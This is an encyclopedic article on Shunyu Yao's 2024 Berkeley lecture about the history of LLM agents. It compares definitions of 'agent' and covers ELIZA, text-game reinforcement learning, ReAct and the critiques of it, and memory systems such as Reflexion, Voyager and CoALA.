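# Shunyu Yao's 2024 Berkeley lecture on the history of LLM agents

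## The lecture and its definition of an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose actions, such as a move in a game, a click on a web page or a command to a robot. The model receives the result of each action as text, then chooses the next action. On 16 September 2024 Shunyu Yao (姚顺雨), a computer scientist who had recently joined OpenAI, gave a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, titled "LLM Agents: Brief History and Overview". It covered where these systems came from and what they still could not do.

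The lecture was the second of twelve in a course that Dawn Song of Berkeley and Xinyun Chen of Google DeepMind ran that autumn. Anyone could follow the course online. A participant's review, *LLM Agents MOOC* (2024), describes it as a seminar that leaned towards research papers. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind had opened the series a week earlier with a lecture on reasoning, so Yao's listeners had already heard that models answer better when they first write out intermediate steps. According to Coconote's *Exploring Large Language Model Agents* (2024), a set of automatically generated notes on Zhou's lecture, the course had more than 400 students on campus and nearly 5,000 online, though it is unknown how many of them heard Yao.

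This account draws on Yao's thesis, papers, slides and interviews of the time, and on three sets of notes by people who followed the lecture: *LLM Agents* by the GitHub user sha-huang, *LLM agents* by gozhiyuan and *LLM agents overview* (2025) by mig217. The wording of the notes is the note-takers', not Yao's.

Yao was born in 1998 and studied in Tsinghua University's selective Yao Class before he went to Princeton (Yu, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*). He is not the physicist of the same romanised name who has worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He came to agents through games. In his doctoral thesis, *Language Agents* (2024), Yao recalls visiting MIT in 2018, when he was trying computer vision and did not know what to do next. A friend showed him the web page of Karthik Narasimhan, a Princeton researcher who worked on text adventure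 games. Yao entered Princeton the following year, told Narasimhan that the new language model GPT-2 ought to be able to solve such games, and became his student. Zork I, one of the earliest text adventure games, was still unsolved when Yao finished his doctorate.

He defended the thesis on 2 May 2024, according to Princeton University's *Shunyu Yao FPO* (2024). Sources differ on whether he moved to OpenAI in June (Caixin Global's *Tencent bets its AI future on 28-year-old from OpenAI*, 2026) or August (a profile by Tech Buzz China, 2026). Either way, he had been there for less than four months when he spoke at Berkeley. On his web page, Yao summed up his work as "I study agents."

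### Models, rewards and the agent loop

An LLM learns from a massive collection of text without human labelling. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts its parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Next-token prediction became interesting for agents because, as a side effect, it lets a user give the trained model a new task by describing it in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, or by including a few solved examples there. Including solved examples is called few-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the parameters. For one experiment in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote solutions to six questions by hand, placed them before a new question and had the model continue in the same manner.

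Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. In Zork I, the player types commands and reads what happens, and the reward comes only with major progress, such as opening a trap door. An RL system may therefore try commands for a very long time before it learns anything.

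One notation covers both approaches. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t from its environment and takes an action a_t. Everything it has observed and done so far, up to the latest observation, makes up its context:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t)

The agent draws its action from a policy π, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the light of that context:

a_t ~ π(a | c_t), where a_t belongs to A

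A is the action space, the set of actions open to the agent. A scene from Zork I in Yao's thesis works as an example. The player stands in a living room with a nailed-shut door and a large oriental rug (o_1). The player types "move rug" (a_1), and the game replies that the rug has slid aside and uncovered a closed trap door (o_2). The context c_2 holds o_1, a_1 and o_2, and a sensible policy puts most of its probability on opening the trap door.

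These two lines contain no terms for language, learning or reward, and they apply equally to a chess program and a robot. Under this definition, agents differ only in their policy, π. In RL, the designer changes the policy by training it on rewards. In a prompted LLM agent, the model is the policy and the text in its prompt is the context, c_t. The surrounding program reads the model's continuation as an action, and the designer changes what the agent does by changing c_t. In 2022, Yao and colleagues identified a weakness in both approaches. A policy that maps c_t directly to an action, a_t, is hard to learn when working out the right action from the context takes a long chain of inference.

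### An intelligent system and its environment

Yao defined an agent as an intelligent system that interacts with some environment. The three note-takers give this definition in almost the same words, but only mig217's *LLM agents overview* includes the clause that the agent does so to achieve specific goals. That clause may be mig217's own addition.

Yao used "environment" broadly. It can be physical, as for a robot or a self-driving car, or digital, as for Siri, the Go program AlphaGo, or DQN, a reinforcement learning program for Atari video games. It can also be human, as for a chatbot, whose environment is the person talking to it.

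Yao offered no test for "intelligent". According to gozhiyuan's *LLM agents*, he remarked that what counts as intelligent changes over time. A changing standard is reasonable for a history that starts in the 1960s, because the definition has to include programs that impressed people then but would impress nobody now. But the word excludes very little, since anything that seemed clever to its contemporaries qualifies, so kinds of agent have to be distinguished mainly by their environment.

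Yao wanted to emphasise this, judging by an interview he gave later the same month, Latent Space's *Language Agents*. He said that when he began his doctorate, "agent" was practically a synonym for reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning for whatever game people were running it on. Language researchers worked on separate tasks, such as summarising or answering questions, and did not think in terms of agents. He was looking for new environments and one general method that would work in all of them.

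His thesis instead sorts environments by their usefulness to a researcher. Humans and the physical world are practical, but gathering data from them is slow and expensive. Games and simulations provide unlimited data but have little practical value. Yao argued that the internet and other real software could offer both advantages, and he built much of his doctoral work on that claim. The lecture's three-way division does not reflect this argument, because its "digital" category includes both Atari and Siri.

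### Text agents, LLM agents, reasoning agents

Yao distinguished three levels of agent within this broad definition. The first is the text agent, whose observations and actions are text. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot, replied using hand-written rules. LSTM-DQN, which Narasimhan and two colleagues published in 2015, learned to play text games by RL. According to sha-huang's *LLM Agents*, each was confined to its own domain and was laborious, ELIZA because people had to write the rules and LSTM-DQN because it needed a numerical reward and extensive training.

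The second level is the LLM agent, which uses an LLM to choose its actions. Yao's examples were SayCan, which directs a robot, and Language Planner, which turns household chores into steps. According to Yao and colleagues, such systems convert sensor input into text, have the model generate an action or a plan, and pass the result to a controller that selects or executes the movements. Using an LLM makes the agent more general, because the model has knowledge of the world that nobody had to program or train for the task. However, Yu Su of Ohio State University noted in his essay *Language agents* that SayCan requires a full list of admissible actions at every step, which is a strong assumption outside a laboratory.

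A reasoning agent, the third level, also uses the LLM to think in writing before and between its actions. ReAct, the method from the 2022 paper, alternates written thoughts with actions and observations. The other example was AutoGPT, an open-source program that tries to pursue a user's goal by itself. According to Su's essay, it received more than 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within four months, although it was experimental and had known, sometimes serious limitations.

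The levels are not entirely consistent. SayCan's robot is on the second level, but the first already requires text input and output, and a robot arm has neither. It qualifies only because other software translates for it. In his thesis, four months before the lecture, Yao defined a "language agent" differently, as one that reasons in natural language to get from observation to action. The form of the observations and actions hardly matters, since a captioning model can turn a camera image into text. Under this definition, only the lecture's third level qualifies, which excludes ELIZA, LSTM-DQN, and systems that use an LLM merely to name the next action.

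The thesis has the cleaner concept of an agent, but the lecture's three levels are better for teaching. The levels also reflect Yao's view as a participant in the field, with his adviser's system near the bottom and his own at the top.

### A plain chatbot as test case

The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Su quoted this definition under the heading "Why agents again?" in the 2024 slide lecture *A holistic and critical look at language agents*. A thermostat fits the textbook definition. Yao's definition is similar, but it omits sensors and actuators and adds the word "intelligent", which excludes thermostats, at least today.

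Su was less concerned with the boundary than with where one starts. On what he called the LLM-first view, a developer takes a language model and makes it into an agent, with prompts and a good deal of engineering around it. On the agent-first view, the developer takes an agent in the old sense and gives it language, for reasoning and for communication. The choice has consequences for research. Someone who takes the second view expects perception, planning and the other old problems of AI to be still there, even if language offers a new way to attack them. Su holds that view, and Yao's lecture belongs with it in spite of its title, since his definition contains no LLM and the LLM arrives only at the second level. (The two were about to teach a conference tutorial together.)

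Engineers wanted a narrower definition. The programmer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter before he settled on his own. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Tools are functions, such as a web search or a code interpreter, that the model can request and whose output is added to its context. Willison also found that the confusion was older than LLMs. In 1994 Michael Wooldridge repeated Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. Yao's definition explains "agent" in terms of "intelligence", so both difficulties apply to it.

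OpenAI, by then Yao's employer, also used a narrower definition. Six months after the Berkeley lecture, its *New tools for building agents* (2025) described agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users", and *A practical guide to building agents*, also from OpenAI, explicitly excludes simple chatbots. Tool use has since entered official usage as well. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by Inside Privacy, treats agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools.

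Take, then, an LLM that answers questions in a chat window and has no search engine, files or other software to operate.

| Definition | Is the plain chatbot an agent? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | It receives messages and acts by replying |
| Yao's lecture | Yes, at level two; at level three if it reasons in writing first | The person is its environment |
| Su, agent-first view | Doubtful | It communicates in language but may not reason in it |
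| Willison | No | It has no tools |
| OpenAI | No | The model does not control a workflow |

Most of the disagreement is about the user's role. In Yao's loop, the user's message is o_t and the agent's reply is a_t, so the user is the environment the agent acts on. For OpenAI, the user is the client, and the environment is something else, such as the booking system or the code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also explicitly separates the user, who makes the initial request, from the environment, where the agent then acts. Yao's view has precedent, since a 1995 definition by Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, reprinted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), lists a user as one possible environment for an agent. In a customer-service system, a person is both client and environment.

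Willison's narrower definition is more useful to someone deciding what to build or permit, because a chatbot without tools can mislead its user but cannot delete a file or issue a refund. However, a history based on that definition could hardly start before the first LLMs, and it would exclude both ELIZA and LSTM-DQN. Yao's definition allows the history to start in 1966 with ELIZA, a chatbot.

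## From rule-based programs to language models, 1966 to 2022

### ELIZA's hand-written rules

Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. The user typed a sentence at a remote typewriter, and the program searched it from left to right for keywords. Each keyword had decomposition rules, which cut the sentence into parts, and reassembly rules, which built a reply from the parts. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, worked through the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The decomposition rule is

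(0 YOU 0 ME)

where 0 stands for any number of words. It yields four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule is

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

where 3 stands for the third part, so ELIZA replies "What makes you think I hate you". The meaning of "hate" plays no role, and any other word in that position would come back in the same way. When a sentence contained several keywords, a rank number decided between them. When it contained none, the program printed a stock remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

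Weizenbaum kept the keywords and rules in a script, separate from the program, so ELIZA could in principle take on any subject. Scripts existed in Welsh and German, but the only serious ones imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. Yao's complaint that ELIZA was tied to one domain and took a lot of manual work is therefore fair.

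Weizenbaum expected readers who understood ELIZA's procedure to stop seeing the program as intelligent and regard it as a curio, an early example of the shifting standard that Yao mentioned. Yao classified ELIZA as the first text agent in retrospect, and it is not clear that Weizenbaum meant it as AI. Lane, Hay and colleagues got the original code running again in December 2024, and their paper *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes the program partly as a platform for experiments on conversation between people and machines.

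### Learning a text game from its rewards

Yao's next example, from almost fifty years later, replaced the hand-written rules with training. In *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015) presented LSTM-DQN, a neural network with two parts. An LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and carries information forward, turns the description on the screen into a vector (a list of numbers). A second network uses this vector to score every verb and object in the game. The value of a two-word command such as "eat apple" is the average of its verb and object scores.

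The scores estimate Q(s, a), the long-term reward to expect from command a when the screen shows text s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next text, and γ, here 0.5, discounts later rewards. Suppose that eating an apple when hungry earns 1 point and every other step costs 0.01. Entering the kitchen, where the apple is, then has a value of −0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.49. Entering a room next to the kitchen has a value of −0.01 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.235. Value spreads backwards from the reward like this, but only once the agent has stumbled on the apple.

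Narasimhan and colleagues built a small game, Home World, with four rooms, 84 words and misleading quests. One quest reads "Not you are sleepy now but you are hungry now", so the player has to eat, not sleep. LSTM-DQN learned to complete 100% of the quests after about 50 rounds of training, or up to 50,000 commands. A version that received the words without their order completed 46%, because it could not tell that quest from the one with "sleepy" and "hungry" swapped.

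The researchers also tried a larger game, Fantasy World, with 1,340 words. LSTM-DQN crossed a broken bridge in 96% of attempts, compared with 82% for the version without word order. A version that used pairs of adjacent words succeeded in 97%, but its average reward was much worse. They left out the game's other quest, finding a secret tomb, because it required planning and memory of past events. LSTM-DQN had no such memory because it received only the current text, o_t, and not the whole context, c_t.

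One experiment partly qualifies Yao's criticism that such agents were confined to a single domain, though it only tested the agent in a new layout of the same four-room house. When Narasimhan and colleagues rearranged the house and kept the trained LSTM, the agent reached the best policy almost 20 rounds sooner than one that started from scratch.

### Playing without the meaning of the words

The network could have achieved its perfect score in Home World without understanding the quests. With four rooms, up to three descriptions of each, and twelve quest texts, the game could show at most 144 different screens, few enough to memorise. Word order may have helped only by letting the network tell the screens apart.

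In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) examined how far RL agents use the meaning of a game's text. They trained several versions of DRRN, a leading RL agent of the time, on twelve text games, including Zork I. One version replaced each observation and command with a fixed random vector, so even two texts that differed by a single word had unrelated vectors. Another received only the name of the current location. A third had to work out each command from the texts before and after it, which pushed the network to keep more of the texts' meaning.

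| Version of the agent | Average final score, as a share of the maximum | Zork I (maximum 350) | Pentari (maximum 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 0.21 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
| Location name only | 0.12 | 29 | 21.7 |
| Random vectors | 0.25 | 35.5 | 51.9 |
| Normal text, with reconstruction of commands | 0.23 | 43.1 | 37.2 |

The random vectors would make a game unplayable for a person, yet the agent did at least as well with them on every game except Zork I. Most of their lead in the average comes from one game, Pentari, so it is safer to conclude that removing the meaning did no harm than that it helped. Removing detail hurt performance, as the location-only version shows. The agent had to tell situations apart, and it could do that with arbitrary labels.

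Yao and colleagues blamed the usual experimental set-up. Researchers trained and tested an agent in the same game, where rewards were mostly predictable, and at each step gave it a list of valid commands short enough to memorise. Meaning became useful when the agents moved to a different game. Yao's team reused the text-reading part of each Zork I agent and trained the rest on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The version that reconstructed commands scored about 1 point out of 7, while the version that used random vectors scored about 0.3. Training from scratch for 100,000 steps had produced only about 0.4.

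In his September 2024 interview, Yao made the stronger claim that RL agents overfit to a text game over millions of steps without understanding language at all. The 2021 experiment supports this for one agent in one set-up, but the paper concluded only that current agents might not be making enough use of meaning.

### GPT-3 and the remedies for question answering

Text-game agents had learned language from the game itself, but OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had already learned it in training, so few-shot prompting was enough to set it a new task. An agent built on such a model could act sensibly without hand-written replies or rewards from the game. According to Yao, researchers then tried LLMs on two kinds of problem, reasoning (such as answering questions) and acting (such as playing games or directing robots), and for a while the two lines of work stayed separate.

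Yao used question answering to show what language models lacked. For questions that needed several steps of inference, researchers had the model write out a chain of thought before its answer. For calculations such as finding prime factors, the model could write a short program for a computer to run. When the model lacked a fact, a retrieval component could find relevant passages in a collection of documents and add them to the context. This failed if the collection was out of date, for example on who the current prime minister was. With tool use, the model could call a calculator or a search engine by producing a special marker in its text.

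Some questions need several of these at once. In his thesis talk, Yao asked whether someone with seven trillion dollars could buy Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft and, if not, how much more they would need. In March 2024, GPT-4 used a chain of thought to add recalled market values of $2.40, $1.20 and $2.50 trillion, got $6.10 trillion, and concluded that the buyer needed another $0.90 trillion. The values were out of date, and the conclusion did not follow from them, since the buyer would have had $0.90 trillion left over. Values from a web search added up to $7.683 trillion, so the buyer was $683 billion short. Answering correctly required retrieval to find the current values and calculation to add them and compare the total with seven trillion dollars.

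Researchers combined methods, for instance by alternating retrieval with reasoning steps. But according to sha-huang's *LLM Agents*, Yao objected that each benchmark (a standard set of test problems) had a different solution. He wanted one simple method that would work across tasks, and presented ReAct as that method.

This part of the lecture simplifies the chronology. Toolformer, one of the tool-use systems in sha-huang's references, appeared in February 2023, four months after ReAct. Because some of the scattered remedies appeared alongside or after ReAct, this part works better as an argument for combining reasoning with action than as a chronological account.

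### Three eras and three representations

Later in the lecture, Yao placed these systems in a wider history of agents. He dated symbolic AI agents from the 1960s to the 1990s, with examples including SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks in response to typed English, and the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep RL agents such as AlphaGo, which use large neural networks to learn from rewards, came in the 2010s. LLM agents followed in the 2020s.

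Yao distinguishes the eras by the form that information takes between observation and action. Given the description of the living room in Zork I, a symbolic agent might turn it into a logical expression such as on(rug, floor) and look for a rule that applies. A deep RL agent turns the description into an embedding, a vector of numbers that a human reader can't interpret. An LLM agent can write an ordinary sentence, such as "The rug may be hiding something."

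According to gozhiyuan's *LLM Agents*, Yao thought that language generalises better because an LLM already has rich priors, meaning knowledge and expectations from its earlier training. In his thesis slides, the older approaches required millions of lines of rules or millions of training iterations, and the results were hard to transfer to a new task. Su added that writing the reasoning out should help because reasoning in words is explicit and can take account of new circumstances. When an agent learns a direct mapping from perception to action, its reasoning is implicit in its parameters, which ties it to its training data.

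LLM agents had two advantages over earlier RL agents, prior training on text and written reasoning, and figures from Yao's thesis talk partly separate them. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the best RL agent succeeded in 28.7% of tasks after 100,000 training steps. An LLM that had seen one worked example and chose actions without writing any thoughts succeeded in 30.1%. When it also wrote out its thoughts, as in ReAct, it succeeded in 40%. Prior training on text therefore seems to explain why the LLM needed so little practice, and written reasoning added about ten percentage points. This comparison leaves out the enormous amount of computation already used to train the LLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

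The scheme also understates how much the representations overlap. An LLM computes with embeddings internally, so its written thoughts are an extra layer on top of the neural representation of the previous era. Giving an agent text doesn't ensure that it relies on the meaning, since the agents in the 2021 experiment received English but didn't need its meaning.

Some old problems remained hard for language models. Yao said in the interview that text games were still very hard for GPT-4. GPT-4 could also be inconsistent, whereas a symbolic rule covers very little but gives the same answer every time. Yao's thesis slides show a thermostat rule from the 1970s: if the temperature is above 72 degrees and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace. When GPT-4 had to complete a similar sentence about air conditioning five times, it wrote "turn off" three times and "turn on" twice.

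### What the short history leaves out

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers developed belief-desire-intention agents, which keep track of their beliefs, their goals and the plans they have committed to. Researchers also designed languages for programs to exchange messages, such as KQML, published in 1994. sha-huang's notes label these decades only "AI winter", a period of low funding and interest, which is misleading for research on agents.

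La Malfa et al. (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that developers of LLM agents are neglecting earlier research on multi-agent systems and risk solving its problems again. Wooldridge, whose 1990s definitions of an agent were discussed earlier, is one of the eight authors. They criticize systems in which several LLMs work together, not Yao's lecture, but they name ReAct as a single-agent technique that overlooks concurrency and shared states. In one example, an agent receives new data from another agent before it has finished with the last batch. Multi-agent researchers already had standard solutions for this, such as storing the data or telling the sender to wait. Yao's loop doesn't represent this problem, because in it the agent and the environment take turns.

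Leaving out belief-desire-intention agents requires correcting only the dates in his account, because these agents typically store their beliefs as symbols and so fit his symbolic category. Leaving out communication between agents is more serious, because his scheme covers only how a single agent gets from observation to action. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) objects to this single-agent focus, arguing that any meaningful environment already contains other agents with their own objectives. Yao's broad definition of an environment allows for these other agents, but their messages are then just more observations.

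Yao called the timeline "a very minimal history", according to sha-huang's notes, and he had much else to cover in the lecture. He knew the older work that he passed over quickly, since his thesis talk went back to the rule systems of the 1940s and to Soar, a long-running architecture for symbolic agents. Even so, the selection favours his own line of research, because nearly everything in it leads to a single agent that reasons in language.

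Su's 2023 essay gives a similar history. Earlier agents, like animals, learned a fixed task through repeated training, while the new ones use language for both thought and communication. Because he included communication, Su could predict more advanced multi-agent systems, which Yao's three representations leave out. But Su also wrote that only humans had used language for thought and communication before these agents, which overlooks the formal languages that programs already used in the 1990s. LLMs let agents communicate in ordinary language without first agreeing on a format. La Malfa and colleagues see both benefits and drawbacks in this, since ordinary language is more ambiguous and less efficient than the older protocols.

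## ReAct, memory and reasoning as an action, 2022 to 2024

### From text games to Wikipedia

ReAct began with text games, which Yao worked on for the first two years of his doctorate. In the September 2024 interview, he said that people reason their way through these games, while the RL agents of the time did not. A person who meets a monster, for example, works out that they need a sword to kill it, that the sword is in another room, and that they must go through a wooden door to get there. Around November 2021, before chain-of-thought prompting had appeared, Yao built a prototype agent that could write down such thoughts between its moves.

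The prototype worked poorly because the games were too hard. The idea succeeded only when Yao interned at Google, which cared more about practical tasks than text games. There he tried it on Wikipedia questions and simpler games. Yao said he had the idea first and then looked for problems that would demonstrate it, which he considered unusual in AI research. The published results therefore come from tasks that suited the method.

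### Thoughts as actions

An agent's action space A normally contains only what its environment accepts, such as search queries or game commands. Yao and colleagues enlarged it:

Â = A ∪ L

L is the set of all possible pieces of text. When the agent picks an element of L, it writes a thought, â_t. The thought has no effect on the environment and brings back no new information. It only extends the context from c_t to (c_t, â_t), and the agent chooses its next real action in the light of this longer context. One full round of thought, action and observation, in the notation of sha-huang's notes on the lecture, gives

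c_t+1 = (c_t, â_t, a_t, o_t+1)

This addressed the weakness that Yao and colleagues had identified in earlier agents, whose policy had to go from context to action in one step. The agent can now write out the intermediate steps. But L is unlimited, so an agent that starts without any knowledge of language could not realistically find useful thoughts by trial and error. ReAct therefore needs a model that is already likely to produce sensible text. The main experiments used Google's PaLM without changing its parameters. The prompt included hand-written examples in which people had typed what they were thinking next to each action.

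One of the model's own solutions illustrates the loop. The task was to check the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010 (o_1). The model wrote that it needed to search for the film (â_1), then searched Wikipedia for the title (a_1). The search returned the opening of the article (o_2). The model wrote that the film was American but made in 2007, not 2010 (â_2), and answered that the evidence refutes the claim (a_2).

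Without thoughts, the same model ran the same search and found the right date, but it accepted the claim without comparing the two. With a chain of thought but no search, it had no source for the date, wrote that the film was made in 2010, and accepted the claim too.

### Results on four benchmarks

Yao and colleagues made their baselines by deleting parts of the same worked examples, so differences in score can't come from a luckier choice of examples. They deleted the thoughts to make the acting-only baseline, and the actions and observations to make the chain-of-thought baseline. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The agent could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with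 an answer.

| Method | HotpotQA (% exact match) | FEVER (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority answer of 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then majority vote if it finds no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, then ReAct if the vote is weak | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best specially trained system | 67.5 | 89.5 |

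ReAct alone did worse on HotpotQA than chain of thought, and even worse than a model that simply answered. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 solutions, 50 correct and 50 wrong from each of ReAct and chain of thought. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought, and often the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that had returned nothing useful.

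Of the correct answers from chain of thought, 14% rested on invented facts or faulty reasoning, compared with 6% of those from ReAct. If only soundly reasoned answers counted, the two methods would score about the same on HotpotQA, at 25 to 26%. This estimate is rough because the 14% represents seven answers and the 6% represents three.

ReAct did much better in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In one of its 134 test games, the player has to put a clean knife on a countertop. The acting-only agent found the knife, tried to clean it before walking to the sink, and then kept repeating commands that did nothing. After picking up the knife, the ReAct agent wrote that it now had to go to the sink. Each method ran with six different prompts. ReAct solved 71% of the games in its best run, 57% on average and 48% in its worst, while the best acting-only run solved 45%. BUTLER, an earlier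 agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of chore, solved 37%. On WebShop, ReAct's success rate was 40%, well short of the 59.6% that expert shoppers achieved.

The kind of thought also seemed to matter. When the thoughts in the examples were only reminders of the current goal and subgoal, the success rate of the best ALFWorld run fell from 71% to 53%. The agent often misjudged whether it had finished a step, or didn't know where to look for an object.

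### The charge of brittleness

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that the thoughts explained ReAct's performance. They ran ReAct on ALFWorld with four newer models and changed only the two worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of games each model solved.

| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
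|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced by an uninformative phrase | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Both examples from another type of chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues concluded that the model mostly imitates examples that closely resemble the task, and that neither the alternation of thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate to 1.6%, although it made little difference to GPT-3.5 Instruct.

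The case against alternating thoughts and actions holds for ALFWorld, at least with the three GPT models. But moving the thoughts to the start doesn't remove them, and household chores such as finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it down are predictable enough to plan in advance. The searches needed to answer a HotpotQA question may be impossible to plan this way, because some depend on what earlier searches find. One question asks for the elevation of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends, and an agent can't plan to search for the High Plains until it learns that they are that area. Verma and colleagues tested only ALFWorld, so they didn't examine the kind of task where alternation could help most.

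The evidence on content is mixed. The uninformative phrase did the GPT models little or no harm, but Claude 3 Opus dropped from 34 solved games out of 60 to 18. The starting scores were also low, given that an older GPT-3 model had reached 78.4% with the best of the original prompts. The format may be part of the reason, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's next action after writing a thought was invalid 80% of the time.

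The most convincing result is the collapse in performance when the examples came from another type of chore. Yao and colleagues had always matched the examples to the chore, so their scores are weak evidence of how well ReAct handles unfamiliar tasks. However, their acting-only agent had the same matched examples, so similarity can't explain the gap between the two agents, though it may explain why either worked at all.

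Training has since made much of this dependence on examples obsolete, and a developer no longer has to find two examples of exactly the right chore. OpenAI's o1, released four days before the lecture, had learned through RL to write a long chain of thought before answering, even without a worked example in its prompt. In the interview, Yao said that developers now used ReAct more implicitly than explicitly, because model makers had optimised their models for reasoning and tool use. Training a model to write more thoughts doesn't settle whether those thoughts guide its actions.

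### Lessons, skills and a log of events

In the lecture, Yao treated a ReAct agent's context as short-term memory. The agent can only add to it, its length is limited, the model may overlook parts of it, and it doesn't carry over to the next task. Long-term memory is information that the agent can write, keep and read later. Yao presented three systems with long-term memory.

The simplest comes from *Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Berman and colleagues, including Yao. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator judges the attempt. If it failed, an LLM reads the record and writes down what went wrong, and the agent has this lesson in its context when it tries again. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug, looked for the lamp in the wrong place and failed. The LLM wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the agent should go there first. The agent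 succeeded on its next attempt.

Yao compared Reflexion to feedback from a boss who explains what to do differently instead of just giving a score of 29. Reflexion changes only the text, whereas ordinary RL would adjust the model's parameters. A ReAct agent using Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games over a dozen rounds of attempts, while an agent that retried without writing lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

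Reflexion's best-known result is in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it solved 91.0% using GPT-4, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. The agent wrote its own tests to check its programs, so its results depended on the quality of those tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, at 77.1% against 80.1%. There, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

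Shinn and colleagues measured the effects of tests and written lessons separately on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% both unaided and with tests alone. With lessons alone it fell to 52%, because it "corrected" programs that were already right. With both it solved 68%. Yao therefore called the evaluator the key bottleneck, since judging a step in a hard mathematical argument may be as difficult as finding it. On WebShop, which required more varied searches, the lessons did not help, and the researchers stopped after four rounds.

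*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored programs instead of advice. It connected GPT-4 to the game Minecraft, where the model wrote code for tasks such as crafting a stone shovel. The game returned error messages, and a second instance of GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete. If it was, the agent saved the program in a library under a description of its purpose. For each new task, the agent retrieved the five most relevant programs and could build on them.

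Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods, while ReAct failed every test of tool-making. Voyager also had a component that proposed suitable tasks, so removing only its library of programs gives a better measure of what memory contributed. In a new world with an empty inventory, the full system succeeded in all 12 attempts at four unfamiliar tasks, and the version without the library succeeded in 11. The library mainly reduced the average number of prompting rounds, from between 26 and 36 to about 20. It also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which went from no successes to four when it could use Voyager's programs.

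The third system, generative agents, is a group of simulated characters in a game world. Each character keeps a log of events and retrieves entries according to how recent, important and relevant they are. It draws general conclusions from these entries, such as "I like to ski now", and uses them to plan its day.

### One scheme for all agents

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which Yao wrote with Theodore Sumers, Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths, proposes a common framework, CoALA, for describing language agents. It defines an agent by its memory, action space and decision procedure. Long-term memory can be episodic (past experiences), semantic (facts) or procedural (skills, including the agent's code and the LLM's parameters). External actions affect the environment. Internal actions are reasoning, which updates short-term memory; retrieval, which reads from long-term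 memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory.

| Agent | Long-term memory it can write to | Internal actions |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | None | None |
| ReAct | None | Reasoning |
| Voyager | Procedural | Reasoning, retrieval, learning |
| Generative agents | Episodic and semantic | Reasoning, retrieval, learning |

The decision procedure determines how an agent gets from these internal actions to an external one. ReAct writes one thought and proposes one action. Tree of Thoughts, another of Yao's methods, proposes several thoughts, has the LLM rate them, and backtracks from bad ones. Once thoughts are treated as actions, a program can search among them much as a chess program searches among moves.

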